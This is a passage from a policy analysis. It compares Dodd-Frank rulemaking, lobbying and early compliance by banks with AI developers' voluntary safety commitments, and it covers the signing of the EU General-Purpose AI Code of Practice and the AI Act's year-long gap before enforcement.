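Federal agencies normally make rules by "notice and comment". An agency publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone for a set period, considers them, and then publishes a final rule. That rule is binding, unlike the EU's Code of practice.

Agency staff often make the most important choices before they publish a proposal. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, gives the example of debit card fees. Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep the fees banks earn on card payments reasonable. Its staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs in the autumn of 2010 and proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, the median cost in the survey. Several of the Fed's governors doubted that it should set prices at all. Banks protested, the Fed received 11,000 comments, and a repeal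 bill nearly passed the Senate. The final rule raised the cap to about 21 cents, the cost at the survey's 80th percentile, but the Fed still set a price.

Agencies do not have to disclose whom they meet before proposing a rule, so outsiders normally learn little about this early stage. But after Dodd-Frank, several agencies voluntarily published logs of their meetings.

### Who met the regulators about the Volcker rule

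Krawiec used the logs to study the Volcker rule, which bans banks from proprietary trading (trading for their own profit instead of for customers) and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Banks may still trade for hedging (offsetting other risks) or market making (standing ready to buy and sell for customers). The agencies had to define the boundary between banned and permitted trades, which is difficult because a bank might buy the same bond for any of these purposes.

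A new council of regulators had six months to study the question, and the agencies then had nine months to adopt rules. The agencies published only a proposal on 11 October 2011, when final rules were almost due, and adopted the final rule in December 2013.

The council received about 8,000 comment letters for its study. Krawiec found that 7,316 of them, or 91%, were versions of one form letter from a campaign by public interest groups. Private individuals wrote another 515 in their own words, averaging 86 words per letter. Many of these people were furious with the banks, but hardly any suggested how to interpret the rule. The longest letter, from a securities industry association, was 19,500 words.

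Industry dominated the meetings even more clearly. The logs contain the following contacts about the Volcker rule between the signing of the Act and the rule's proposal.

| Who met the agencies | Contacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | 351 | 78.2% |
| Law firms representing them | 35 | 7.8% |
| Financial trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 | 7.1% |
| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4.2% |
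| Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors and their staff | 12 | 2.7% |

JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 contacts, nearly as many as the last two groups together. But Krawiec counted a meeting once for each organisation that attended. For example, one meeting between four trade unions and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, counts as four contacts. There were therefore fewer separate meetings than the contacts shown in the table.

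Krawiec expected some financial firms to oppose each other. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks, so they could have gained from a strict ban. Instead, hedge funds and private equity funds asked for delays and a narrow reading of the rule, because they wanted to keep the money banks invested with them. The agencies therefore heard little disagreement within the industry.

Krawiec states that these figures show attempted influence, not actual influence. A bank might attend 27 meetings and get nothing it asked for. Lowry and Volkova give two reasons why companies lobby agencies: to supply technical knowledge that officials lack, and to obtain benefits such as exemptions. A count of meetings doesn't show which reason applied, and a bank may do both in the same meeting.

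### Who got something from lobbying

One way to gauge influence more directly is to check whom the agencies cite in their rules. Ban and You (2019), in *Presence and influence in lobbying*, collected data on more than 2,900 organisations that had lobbied on Dodd-Frank in Congress, at the agencies or both, and checked which of them the SEC cited in its final rules. Organisations that had met with the SEC or hired its former employees were much more likely to be cited. The SEC also cited comments from trade associations and members of Congress more than those from other organisations.

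A citation shows that officials noticed an argument, but they may cite it only to explain why they rejected it. The link with former SEC employees is also hard to interpret. They may know how to persuade their old colleagues, or the organisations with the most at stake may both hire them and write better comments.

Libgober instead asked whether investors thought that companies had gained. He found the exact minute at which the Fed announced 52 proposed and 37 final rules under Dodd-Frank. From 904 meeting logs and 7,709 comments, he identified the listed companies that had lobbied over each rule and followed their share prices for up to three hours after the announcement. He measured each price change as

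Y = (P₁ − P₀) / (σ√t),

where P₀ is the price at the announcement, P₁ is the price t minutes later, and σ is how much the price typically moves in a minute. Dividing by σ√t puts calm and volatile shares on the same scale. If a share typically moves 5 cents a minute, for example, its typical movement over an hour is 5 × √60, or about 39 cents. A rise of 19 cents would then count as half a standard deviation.

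Companies that had met the Fed before a proposal gained about half a standard deviation when it came out. These gains totaled more than $4 billion after 30 minutes and more than $10 billion after three hours. Their most similar competitors, which had not met the Fed about the rule, also gained, by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. The difference between the two groups was worth $1.5 billion to $5 billion.

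After final rules were issued, the shares of companies that had submitted written comments did somewhat better than those of all competitors that had not commented, but almost exactly as well as those of their closest competitors. Equitable Growth's *Can the financial benefit of lobbying be quantified?* reports an earlier estimate by Carpenter and Libgober that banks that commented on proposed rules gained $3.2 billion to $7 billion in extra stock market returns.

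Libgober also read 215 comment letters from listed companies and checked the first three requests in each against the final rule. About three-quarters of the letters got at least a partial concession, but only 5% got all three requests in full. In the hour after the announcement, shares rose slightly on average if the company had won something and fell slightly if it had won nothing. Many companies asked for more time, as European companies later did in their campaign to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. Delay spares a company the cost of complying in a hurry, lets it keep earning from a practice the rule will ban, and gives Congress time to change its mind.

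It is impossible to tell from the share prices what the Fed would have done without the meetings. Investors may have feared a harsher rule and bought shares in relief, which would also explain why competitors gained. Or the competitors may have benefited from concessions that others won, in which case the comparison understates the value of lobbying. Libgober therefore treats a causal interpretation as plausible but speculative.

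A rising share price is also an imperfect sign of lobbying success. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) describes a study that traced changes in SEC rules to individual comment letters. When companies successfully lobbied for their managers' interests, their shares fell by 0.72% relative to the market over three days. Shares in companies whose letters the SEC did not cite rose by 0.68%. Those rules concerned corporate governance, where managers can gain at shareholders' expense. Managers and shareholders usually want the same thing on bank fees, so Libgober's measure is more suitable there.

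### Smaller trading books, similar risk

Banks began changing their business before the Volcker rule was final. The rule did not require full compliance until 2015 at the earliest, and Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were among the banks that announced changes before then. In VoxEU's *Full compliance?*, the economists Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte describe how banks closed proprietary trading desks and sold shares in hedge funds.

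To find out what these announcements meant in practice, Keppo and Korte used quarterly data on all US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The data ran from 2004 to 2013, according to slides on this research (Chung, Korte and colleagues, 2015, *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*). The rule mattered most to banks with large trading books (assets held for trading) and large investments outside banking. Keppo and Korte compared how these banks and the others changed after July 2010, which removes shared trends such as the recovery from the crisis.

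In the published paper, Keppo and Korte (2018), also titled *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, the affected banks reduced their trading books relative to total assets by 2.34% more than other banks did. Yet their overall risk did not fall as a result. One of the measures of risk was the z-score,

z = (r + k) / σ,

where r is the bank's return on its assets, k is its capital as a share of assets, and σ is the volatility of the return. A higher score means a safer bank. A bank with a 1% return, 9% capital and 2% volatility has a z-score of 5, so its return would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

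A bank can trade less and remain just as risky if it also hedges less. Its total risk depends on how much its banking and trading profits vary and on whether they move together:

total variance = b² + t² + 2ρbt.

Here b and t are the standard deviations of banking and trading profits, and ρ is the correlation between them. When ρ is negative, trading tends to make money when banking loses it. Suppose b is $2 million, t is $1 million, and ρ is −0.25. The total variance is 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, which gives a standard deviation of $2 million. If the bank halves its trading risk to $0.5 million but ρ rises to −0.125, the variance is 4 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 4, so the bank is as risky as before.

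Keppo and Korte found signs of such a shift. In their working paper, the correlation between trading and banking profits fell at banks in general but rose significantly at the most affected ones. They concluded that banks had a target level of risk and kept to it by other means when they reduced their trading books. The evidence on hedging is weaker than the evidence on trading books, and they call it only "some evidence" in the published paper.

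The most affected banks were large trading banks, and new international capital rules made trading more expensive for them in the same years. Some of the reduction in their trading books may have been a response to the capital rules rather than to Dodd-Frank.

Later studies are more favourable to the Volcker rule. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021) used weekly trading profits that banks report confidentially to regulators. It estimated that US banks' trading was heavily exposed to the stock market before the rule, and that banks cut this exposure afterwards. Modig, Inanoglu and Lynch (2025) studied the 21 largest US trading firms during 100 days of market turmoil around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The firms' trading profits looked like income from fees, commissions and the difference between buying and selling prices, as one would expect from firms serving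 customers.

These findings partly conflict with those of Keppo and Korte, who found some evidence that affected banks' trading became riskier. Timing may explain some of the difference. Until 2013 no agency had finished defining which trading was banned, so banks could close the desks that were obviously proprietary and leave the rest alone. The later studies could also cover the period when banks had to obey the final rule. Better data may matter too, since weekly profits measure trading risk far better than quarterly accounts do.

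### Mortgage lending without a known debt limit

Dodd-Frank also required mortgage lenders to make sure that borrowers could repay, and it let borrowers sue lenders that did not. A lender would have some legal protection if the loan was a "qualified mortgage", a category that regulators still had to define.

In May 2011 the Fed proposed two definitions. One of them included the borrower's debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments, but did not say how high it could be. Lenders expected a limit between 36% and 43%, because other federal rules or proposals used those figures. In January 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a new agency that had taken over the work, set the limit at 43% and decided how strong the legal protection would be.

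*Lending on hold* (Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, 2015), a working paper by economists at the Fed, examined what lenders did while the rule was pending. The share of new loans with debt-to-income ratios of 37% to 43% fell, while the share with ratios below 21% rose. Both trends reversed after the final rule. But mortgage rates were also falling while the rule was pending. Lower rates reduce monthly payments, and with them debt-to-income ratios, so the overall figures alone are weak evidence that the pending rule changed lending.

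The economists therefore compared banks with each other. They searched more than 2,500 comment letters for words that expressed uncertainty or had negative meanings, and used the share of such words to measure how uncertain each bank was. They then matched the banks with 1.86 million mortgages and estimated

y = β(P × U) + bank effects + month effects + error.

Here y is a bank's lending in a given month, U is the bank's uncertainty, and P equals 1 while the rule was pending and 0 otherwise. The bank effects remove lasting differences between banks, and the month effects remove changes that affected all banks equally. A negative β means that banks with greater uncertainty reduced their lending more than other banks did while the rule was pending.

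At a bank with uncertainty one standard deviation above average, loans in the 37–43% range fell by 31% relative to the safest loans. The number of new loans in that range also fell, by 1.57 standard deviations. Total US lending still grew in most categories, so the more uncertain banks were holding back during a recovery.

The size of this effect is doubtful. The economists gave banks that sent no comment an uncertainty score of zero, although many of those banks may have been just as worried. Among banks that did comment, the fall in the number of loans was 0.15 standard deviations, about a tenth of the first estimate.

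Banks that were more uncertain about the rule also made fewer of the safest loans, which no plausible debt limit would have affected. The undecided legal protection may explain this, because it mattered for every loan. In the comment letters, expressions of uncertainty appeared alongside words about legal protection even more often than alongside words about debt ratios. But banks that wrote anxiously about the rule may also have been anxious about the economy.

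To deal with this problem, the economists compared banks by how often borrowers had sued them under an older lending law. Banks that had been sued more often had more reason to want legal protection. The economists counted only cases that had ended before 2004, to exclude disputes caused by the housing boom. Banks with more of these lawsuits wrote more anxious comments and cut their lending more. This supports the explanation, unless such banks also differed in some other way that affected their lending after 2011.

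The final rule covered only applications from January 2014 onwards. Loans made while it was pending did not need its protection, so banks could have rushed to make riskier loans first. The working paper suggests that lenders instead acted early because changing their loan approval systems was slow and expensive. They may also have worried that they would be unable to sell risky loans later.

Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016) are more cautious in the published version. They write that the rule-making process was "correlated with" a reduction in lending and call their evidence on uncertainty "suggestive". They also consider other explanations, including demands by government-sponsored mortgage companies that banks buy back bad loans.

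The CFPB later replaced the 43% limit with a test based mainly on the loan's price. In March 2026 the White House ordered the agency to consider removing "unnecessarily burdensome" parts of the mortgage rules (Orrick, 2026).

### Why banks reacted differently to the two rules

Banks knew which activity the Volcker rule would make them give up. A desk that traded only for the bank's own profit would be illegal under almost any final wording, so a bank could close it early with little risk of misjudging the final rule. Closing the desk also gave the bank something to announce to regulators and investors. The rule did not stop the bank from taking similar risks elsewhere.

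Mortgage lenders knew the purpose of their rule but not which loans would qualify, so they could not comply early. They also could not easily get out of a 30-year loan once they had made it. Lending more cautiously while they waited for the rule cost them little, because a bank that turns down a doubtful borrower loses only the profit on that loan.

The same bank could react in both ways at once. Before the rules were finished, banks' behavior depended more on what the statute had already settled than on their general attitude to regulation.

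### What carries over to AI developers

The American lobbying studies suggest looking for influence before the first draft. Critics of the EU's Code of Practice mostly compared one published draft with the next. This method would have missed the Fed's most important decision on debit cards, because the Fed's staff chose a price cap before any draft existed. Model providers also attended a workshop with the Code's chairs before its first draft, so a full account of their influence would have to include what the providers said there.

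Banks' response to the Volcker rule suggests that developers will act early on duties that are specific and visible, such as publishing a document or dropping a named practice. Such acts are not proof of lower risk. Banks reduced their trading books but kept their overall risk, and a developer could similarly publish every required document while spending less time testing its models.

The mortgage study is harder to apply to AI developers, because a developer loses far more by holding back a flagship model than a bank does by refusing a doubtful loan. Uncertainty about the rules is more likely to affect a developer's minor products and individual design choices, such as which training data to use.

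Banks also had supervisors long before Dodd-Frank. They needed licences, and examiners could ask about a trading desk years before the ban applied. A bank that ignored an approaching rule risked annoying an authority whose approval it would need for other things, which may explain part of banks' early compliance. Developers of general-purpose models had no comparable supervisor when the AI Act entered into force, so they had less reason to comply early.

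The same supervision made banks' conduct measurable. Banks file accounts in a standard form every quarter, whether or not a new rule is coming, and US law requires most mortgage lenders to report their applications and decisions. AI developers mostly choose which safety tests to publish and can change them from one model to the next, and there is no agreed equivalent of the z-score for these companies. Share prices would not help much either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had no listed shares while the experts were drafting the Code, and the Code's effect on Google's or Microsoft's share price would have been impossible to separate from everything else that moves it.

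The AI Office can now demand information from providers, which could produce better data for the next set of rules. But to measure how developers' behavior changed during the first gap, researchers would need comparable records from before August 2024, which the Act did not require developers to keep.

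## Voluntary commitments and the decision to sign the code

AI developers made voluntary safety promises before the EU adopted the AI Act and have made more since. Some of these promises aren't backed by any law, but a company that signs the EU's Code of practice promises to meet an existing legal duty in a particular way. Both kinds of promise limit a company's freedom and may cost it money, so it needs a reason to bind itself before it has to.

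### Why a company would bind itself early

A company may hope to persuade lawmakers that a binding law is unnecessary, or that a mild one will do. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls the threat of regulation the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself.

If a law is coming anyway, a company can try to influence its content. Officials who lack expertise often look at what leading companies already do, so one developer's practice can become a requirement for all developers. This happened with safety frameworks, in which developers of the most capable models explain how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes these documents as central to the promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul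 in 2024 and to the EU's Code.

Developers also make voluntary commitments to attract customers. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model cannot see how the developer trained or tested it, so the bank may prefer a developer that has made public commitments.

A company may also want to raise its rivals' costs. Suppose a rule on safety testing would cost a large developer €1 million, because it already does most of the tests, but would cost a smaller competitor €5 million. The large developer might welcome the rule. A voluntary promise doesn't bind the competitor, however, so it raises rivals' costs only if customers start to demand the same from everyone or lawmakers copy it into law.

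### How voluntary restraint can prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how companies can forestall regulation. People who want a law must spend time and money organising and lobbying for it. If companies restrain themselves first, the law would bring the public less additional benefit, and campaigning for it may no longer be worthwhile.

In a simplified version of the argument, a campaign would certainly succeed. The law would be worth B to the public, the companies' voluntary restraint is worth V, and the campaign would cost K. People campaign only if

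B − V > K.

Suppose the law is worth €10 million to the public and a campaign for it costs €4 million. If companies do nothing, the public gains €6 million by campaigning. If companies offer restraint worth slightly more than €6 million, the law would add less than €4 million, so nobody campaigns. The public is slightly better off than if it had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid a stricter law.

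The companies' offer is therefore weaker than the law it replaces by roughly the cost of a campaign. Companies must offer €9 million if a scandal has already angered voters and campaigning costs only €1 million, but they need not offer anything if campaigning costs more than €10 million.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the argument on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases when the threat grew. This fits the theory, but areas with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who object to pollution, and companies may have been responding to them.

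A voluntary agreement does not always prevent a law, because a law may have been unlikely anyway. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may use such agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out stronger ones. In that case, companies give up little and the government can still claim to have acted.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

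If an industry avoids a law by restraining itself, all its companies benefit, but each bears the burden of its own restraint. Each therefore has an incentive to join a common programme and leave the restraint to the others. The American chemical industry is the classic example.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

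The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes prescribed what companies should do but not what they should achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much. It could redesign a production process or just use less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

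Supporters of such programmes expected peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good practice to be enough. Critics expected heavy polluters to join so they could hide among better companies, and expected members to adopt the codes only on paper. King and Lenox compared participants with other chemical companies and found no sign that membership made companies improve faster. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

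The comparison with non-members was essential. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Researchers who studied only members would have found falling pollution and might have credited the programme.

By 2002 the association had replaced the original codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The American nuclear industry had both. Its association twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered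 a shutdown.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

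The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then available. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model without the promised tests and still keep its word. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the best one the company itself had produced.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the full team settled the rest.

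The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study's main limitation is that a company scored zero if it kept a promise without publishing evidence, although only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. The 17% therefore measures how much companies disclosed about their security, and their actual security may have been much better. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough for two of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

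Some scores were too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but companies that made no such models received full marks. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%. Vague wording also made points easy to earn. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

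The study also could not show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

There is also little evidence that the commitments forestalled a law. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act five months after the first companies signed. The US Congress passed no comparable law, but its members were too divided to pass one anyway.

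### Seoul, the AI Pact and the 2026 White House accord

In Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows it, and many of its own employees can't either.

Homewood and colleagues recommend that an independent party review whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews. These reviews do not establish whether a framework is strict enough, and a weak framework is easier to follow. Reviewers could also leak sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

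The EU's AI Pact was less demanding than the code. In September 2024, more than a hundred companies signed its pledges, promising at least to draw up a strategy for managing AI, identify which of their systems might be high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. These steps were preparation for the AI Act, so a company that kept its pledge was mostly doing early what it would have had to do later. Companies then had less reason to hurry when the high-risk rules were postponed.

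On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

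The external auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring mechanism. But the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Unless the company publishes the report, outsiders will have little more evidence than Wang and colleagues had.

The accord fits Lyon's explanation better than the theory of pre-emption. Trump opposed legislation and Congress was at an impasse, so the companies had little prospect of a federal law to pre-empt. They may still have wanted to reduce pressure for one later, because security incidents that summer had alarmed the public. The accord says it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

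### What signing the Code gives a company

A company that breaks a promise to the White House mainly risks its reputation. The Code is different because the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signing can make compliance easier to prove, but it cannot prevent a law that already exists.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The expectation about fines has a basis in Article 101 of the Act, which requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

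Signatories can also join a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among its members when it first met on 30 January 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*. The Code leaves many questions open, such as when one model is "similarly safe" to another, and signatories can discuss them as a group with their supervisor, an opportunity that a company gives up if it refuses to sign.

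In return, a signatory accepts specific measures, such as external evaluation of its most capable models, when under the Act alone it could argue for alternatives. It also gives the AI Office a list of commitments to check. A company that promised a particular test and didn't do it will find it hard to argue that its duties were unclear.

The Commission has described the consequences of refusal most fully for its second code, on labelling AI-generated content. According to its *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and may have to carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the code. They may therefore have to study the code in detail anyway and justify each difference.

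A company that signs the labelling code can later withdraw by sending a letter from an executive at the same level as the one who signed. It then loses the benefits of signing.

### Who signed the Code, and why Meta refused

The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began (Kroet, 2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Europe's Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

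Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected that the rest of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta had already refused on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also predicted that it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

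Google had similar objections but signed. In its announcement on 30 July, it worried that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, particularly if they delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Since both companies thought the Code asked for too much, Meta's stated reasons do not fully explain why it alone refused.

Meta's business may explain part of the difference. It had released its main models for anyone to download, and a developer cannot easily monitor or withdraw a model once others have copies. Some of the Code's safety measures would therefore have been harder for Meta to carry out than for a company that sells access through its own servers. Meta had also publicly threatened not to sign, and officials might have taken its next threat less seriously if it had signed anyway.

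By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. All the large developers on the first list remained, and only smaller companies had dropped off. It is unclear whether those companies withdrew or had never provided general-purpose models. Meta was still absent, as were Apple, Nvidia and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Meta had refused to sign, but a company may be absent without having refused, for instance because it sees no need to sign for the models it offers in the EU.

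### The code on labelling AI-generated content

The EU published its labelling code in June 2026, two months before the transparency duties began. One section is for providers of generative AI, which must mark their output in a form that software can detect. The other is for organisations that use such systems and must label deepfakes and some AI-written texts. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and about half were small or recently founded companies.

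This is more than seven times the number that signed the Code of practice at first, but many more organisations were eligible. Only developers of general-purpose models have a reason to sign the Code of practice, while an airline, a newspaper or a central bank can publish an AI-generated image. Signatories of the section for users include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania.

Companies may also gain more by signing the labelling code. National authorities supervise most of the duties it covers, and the European Commission warns that different authorities will individually assess the methods of companies that do not sign. A company active in many EU countries can avoid much of this by signing once. Providers of general-purpose models deal mainly with the AI Office, so they have less to gain in this way.

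Providers of general-purpose models signed their Code a year before anyone could fine them, whereas authorities could enforce most of the labelling duties from the day those duties took effect. Some organisations may have signed the labelling code only because a penalty was close.

Comparing the same companies across several promises is more informative than looking at the totals. The table gives each company's score in Wang and colleagues' study and shows whether the company made the later commitments.

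| Company | 2023 White House commitments | Code of practice | Labelling code, provider section | 2026 White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | 77% | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | 73% | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Amazon | 67% | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Meta | 67% | Refused | Signed | Signed |
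| IBM | 53% | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not listed | Not listed | Signed |
| Apple | 13% | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI | Did not take part | Safety chapter only | Not listed | Signed |

Meta signed the labelling code and both sets of American commitments, so it evidently does not object to all voluntary promises or all EU codes. It refused to sign the Code of practice because of what that Code required. Amazon and IBM signed the Code of practice and the 2023 commitments, but neither is listed as a signatory of the labelling code or the 2026 accord. Companies seem to decide on each document separately, so a single signature is weak evidence of a company's general attitude to regulation.

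### Whether signing changes what companies do

Companies that signed the whole Code had already scored higher than other companies on voluntary commitments. In Wang and colleagues' study of 16 companies, the seven that later signed the whole Code averaged 68% on the White House commitments, while the other nine averaged just over 40%. The evidence for these scores dates from at least seven months before the Commission announced the first signatories, so signing cannot have caused the difference. Some of the nine had less reason to sign, since they mainly build on other companies' models.

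A hypothetical example shows why better-prepared companies would be more likely to sign. Suppose that following the Code costs €10 million and that signing is worth €3 million to any company. A developer that already does 80% of what the Code requires would have to spend only €2 million more, so it signs. A developer that does 40% would have to spend €6 million more, so it does not. The signatory then does 100% of what the Code requires and its competitor 40%, but signing accounts for only a third of that gap because the signatory was already at 80%.

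Critics of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, feared that poor performers could hide behind membership. Its members assessed themselves, whereas the AI Office can check the claims of companies that sign the Code. The prospect of a check may have discouraged companies from signing if they intended to do nothing, but it was a weaker deterrent in the Code's first year, before the Office could impose fines.

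To separate the effect of signing from the choice to sign, researchers would have to compare how much each group changed:

effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (N₁ − N₀).

Here S is the average score of signatories and N is the average for the other companies, before (0) and after (1) the signing. Suppose that signatories rose from 68% to 78% and the others from 41% to 47%. The signatories would be 31 points ahead, but the estimated effect of signing would be only 4 points, because their scores rose by 10 points and the others' by 6.

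Even this estimate would be unreliable for the Code. Meta is the only large Western developer that publicly refused to sign, so one company's decisions could determine the result for the comparison group. Amazon signed and had the same 2023 score as Meta, but their models and businesses differ too much for a fair test. The comparison could also understate the Code's influence if companies that refuse to sign must explain how their measures differ from the Code's, because they may adopt some of it to avoid having to defend the differences.

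xAI allows a comparison within one company, between the safety measures it promised and the copyright measures it rejected. But it chose the chapter it agreed with, so it might have treated safety more seriously without signing anything.

Evidence from signatories' conduct is still limited. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained at the end of July 2026 how its safety work followed the Code. This was a year after OpenAI signed the Code and days before the Commission could fine the company. Approaching enforcement may have prompted the explanation, though OpenAI could have adopted the practices much earlier.

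*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Both had signed the whole Code and had the two highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study. Their models are among the most capable, which may attract more attention and create more opportunities for serious incidents. Still, signing every code and publishing more than competitors does not guarantee that a company can control its models.

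## Duties that applied a year before they could be enforced

Providers of new general-purpose models had to comply with the AI Act from 2 August 2025, whether or not they signed the Code. The Commission could not fine them until a year later. Outsiders can see little of what providers did in that year, because most of the documents the Act requires go to authorities or business customers. The main exception is the public summary of training content. Anyone can look for it, check its date and compare it with the official template.

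### What the AI Office could do in the first year

Article 53 already required providers to cooperate with the Commission and to hand over technical documentation on request. But the articles that let the AI Office formally request information, evaluate models and demand changes began to apply only in August 2026, along with the fines, so until then the Office could do little except repeat a question that a provider had ignored.

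The Commission presented the year as a time to help companies prepare. In an announcement carried by EUbusiness, it promised that the Office would work closely with providers, especially those that followed the Code. It also promised that, until enforcement began, the Office would assume that signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments were acting in good faith, and would not accuse them of breaking the Act.

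Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the Office's approach that year "very cooperative". But Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in August 2026 that some developers had not answered informal requests about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Whether fines can cover that year

A provider that still owed a summary on 2 August 2026 was breaking the Act on a day when the Commission could fine it, so it cannot escape a fine by arguing that the breach began earlier.

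The law is less clear if a provider published its summary months late but before enforcement began. The Commission could argue that the duty was binding throughout and that the Act had announced the maximum fine in 2024, so the provider knew the risk. The provider could reply that the article on fines did not yet apply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when someone committed an offence, and EU courts have given companies similar protection against competition fines. The provider seems to have the better argument, because lawmakers deliberately delayed the article on fines by a year.

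Some breaches began before August 2026 and continued afterwards. The Commission must consider a breach's duration when setting a fine, but the Act does not specify whether the months before enforcement count. If they do not, a provider that published in the last week of July 2026 avoided the same fines as one that published a year earlier, and a company that cared only about fines would have waited until just before enforcement began.

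### What the summary must contain

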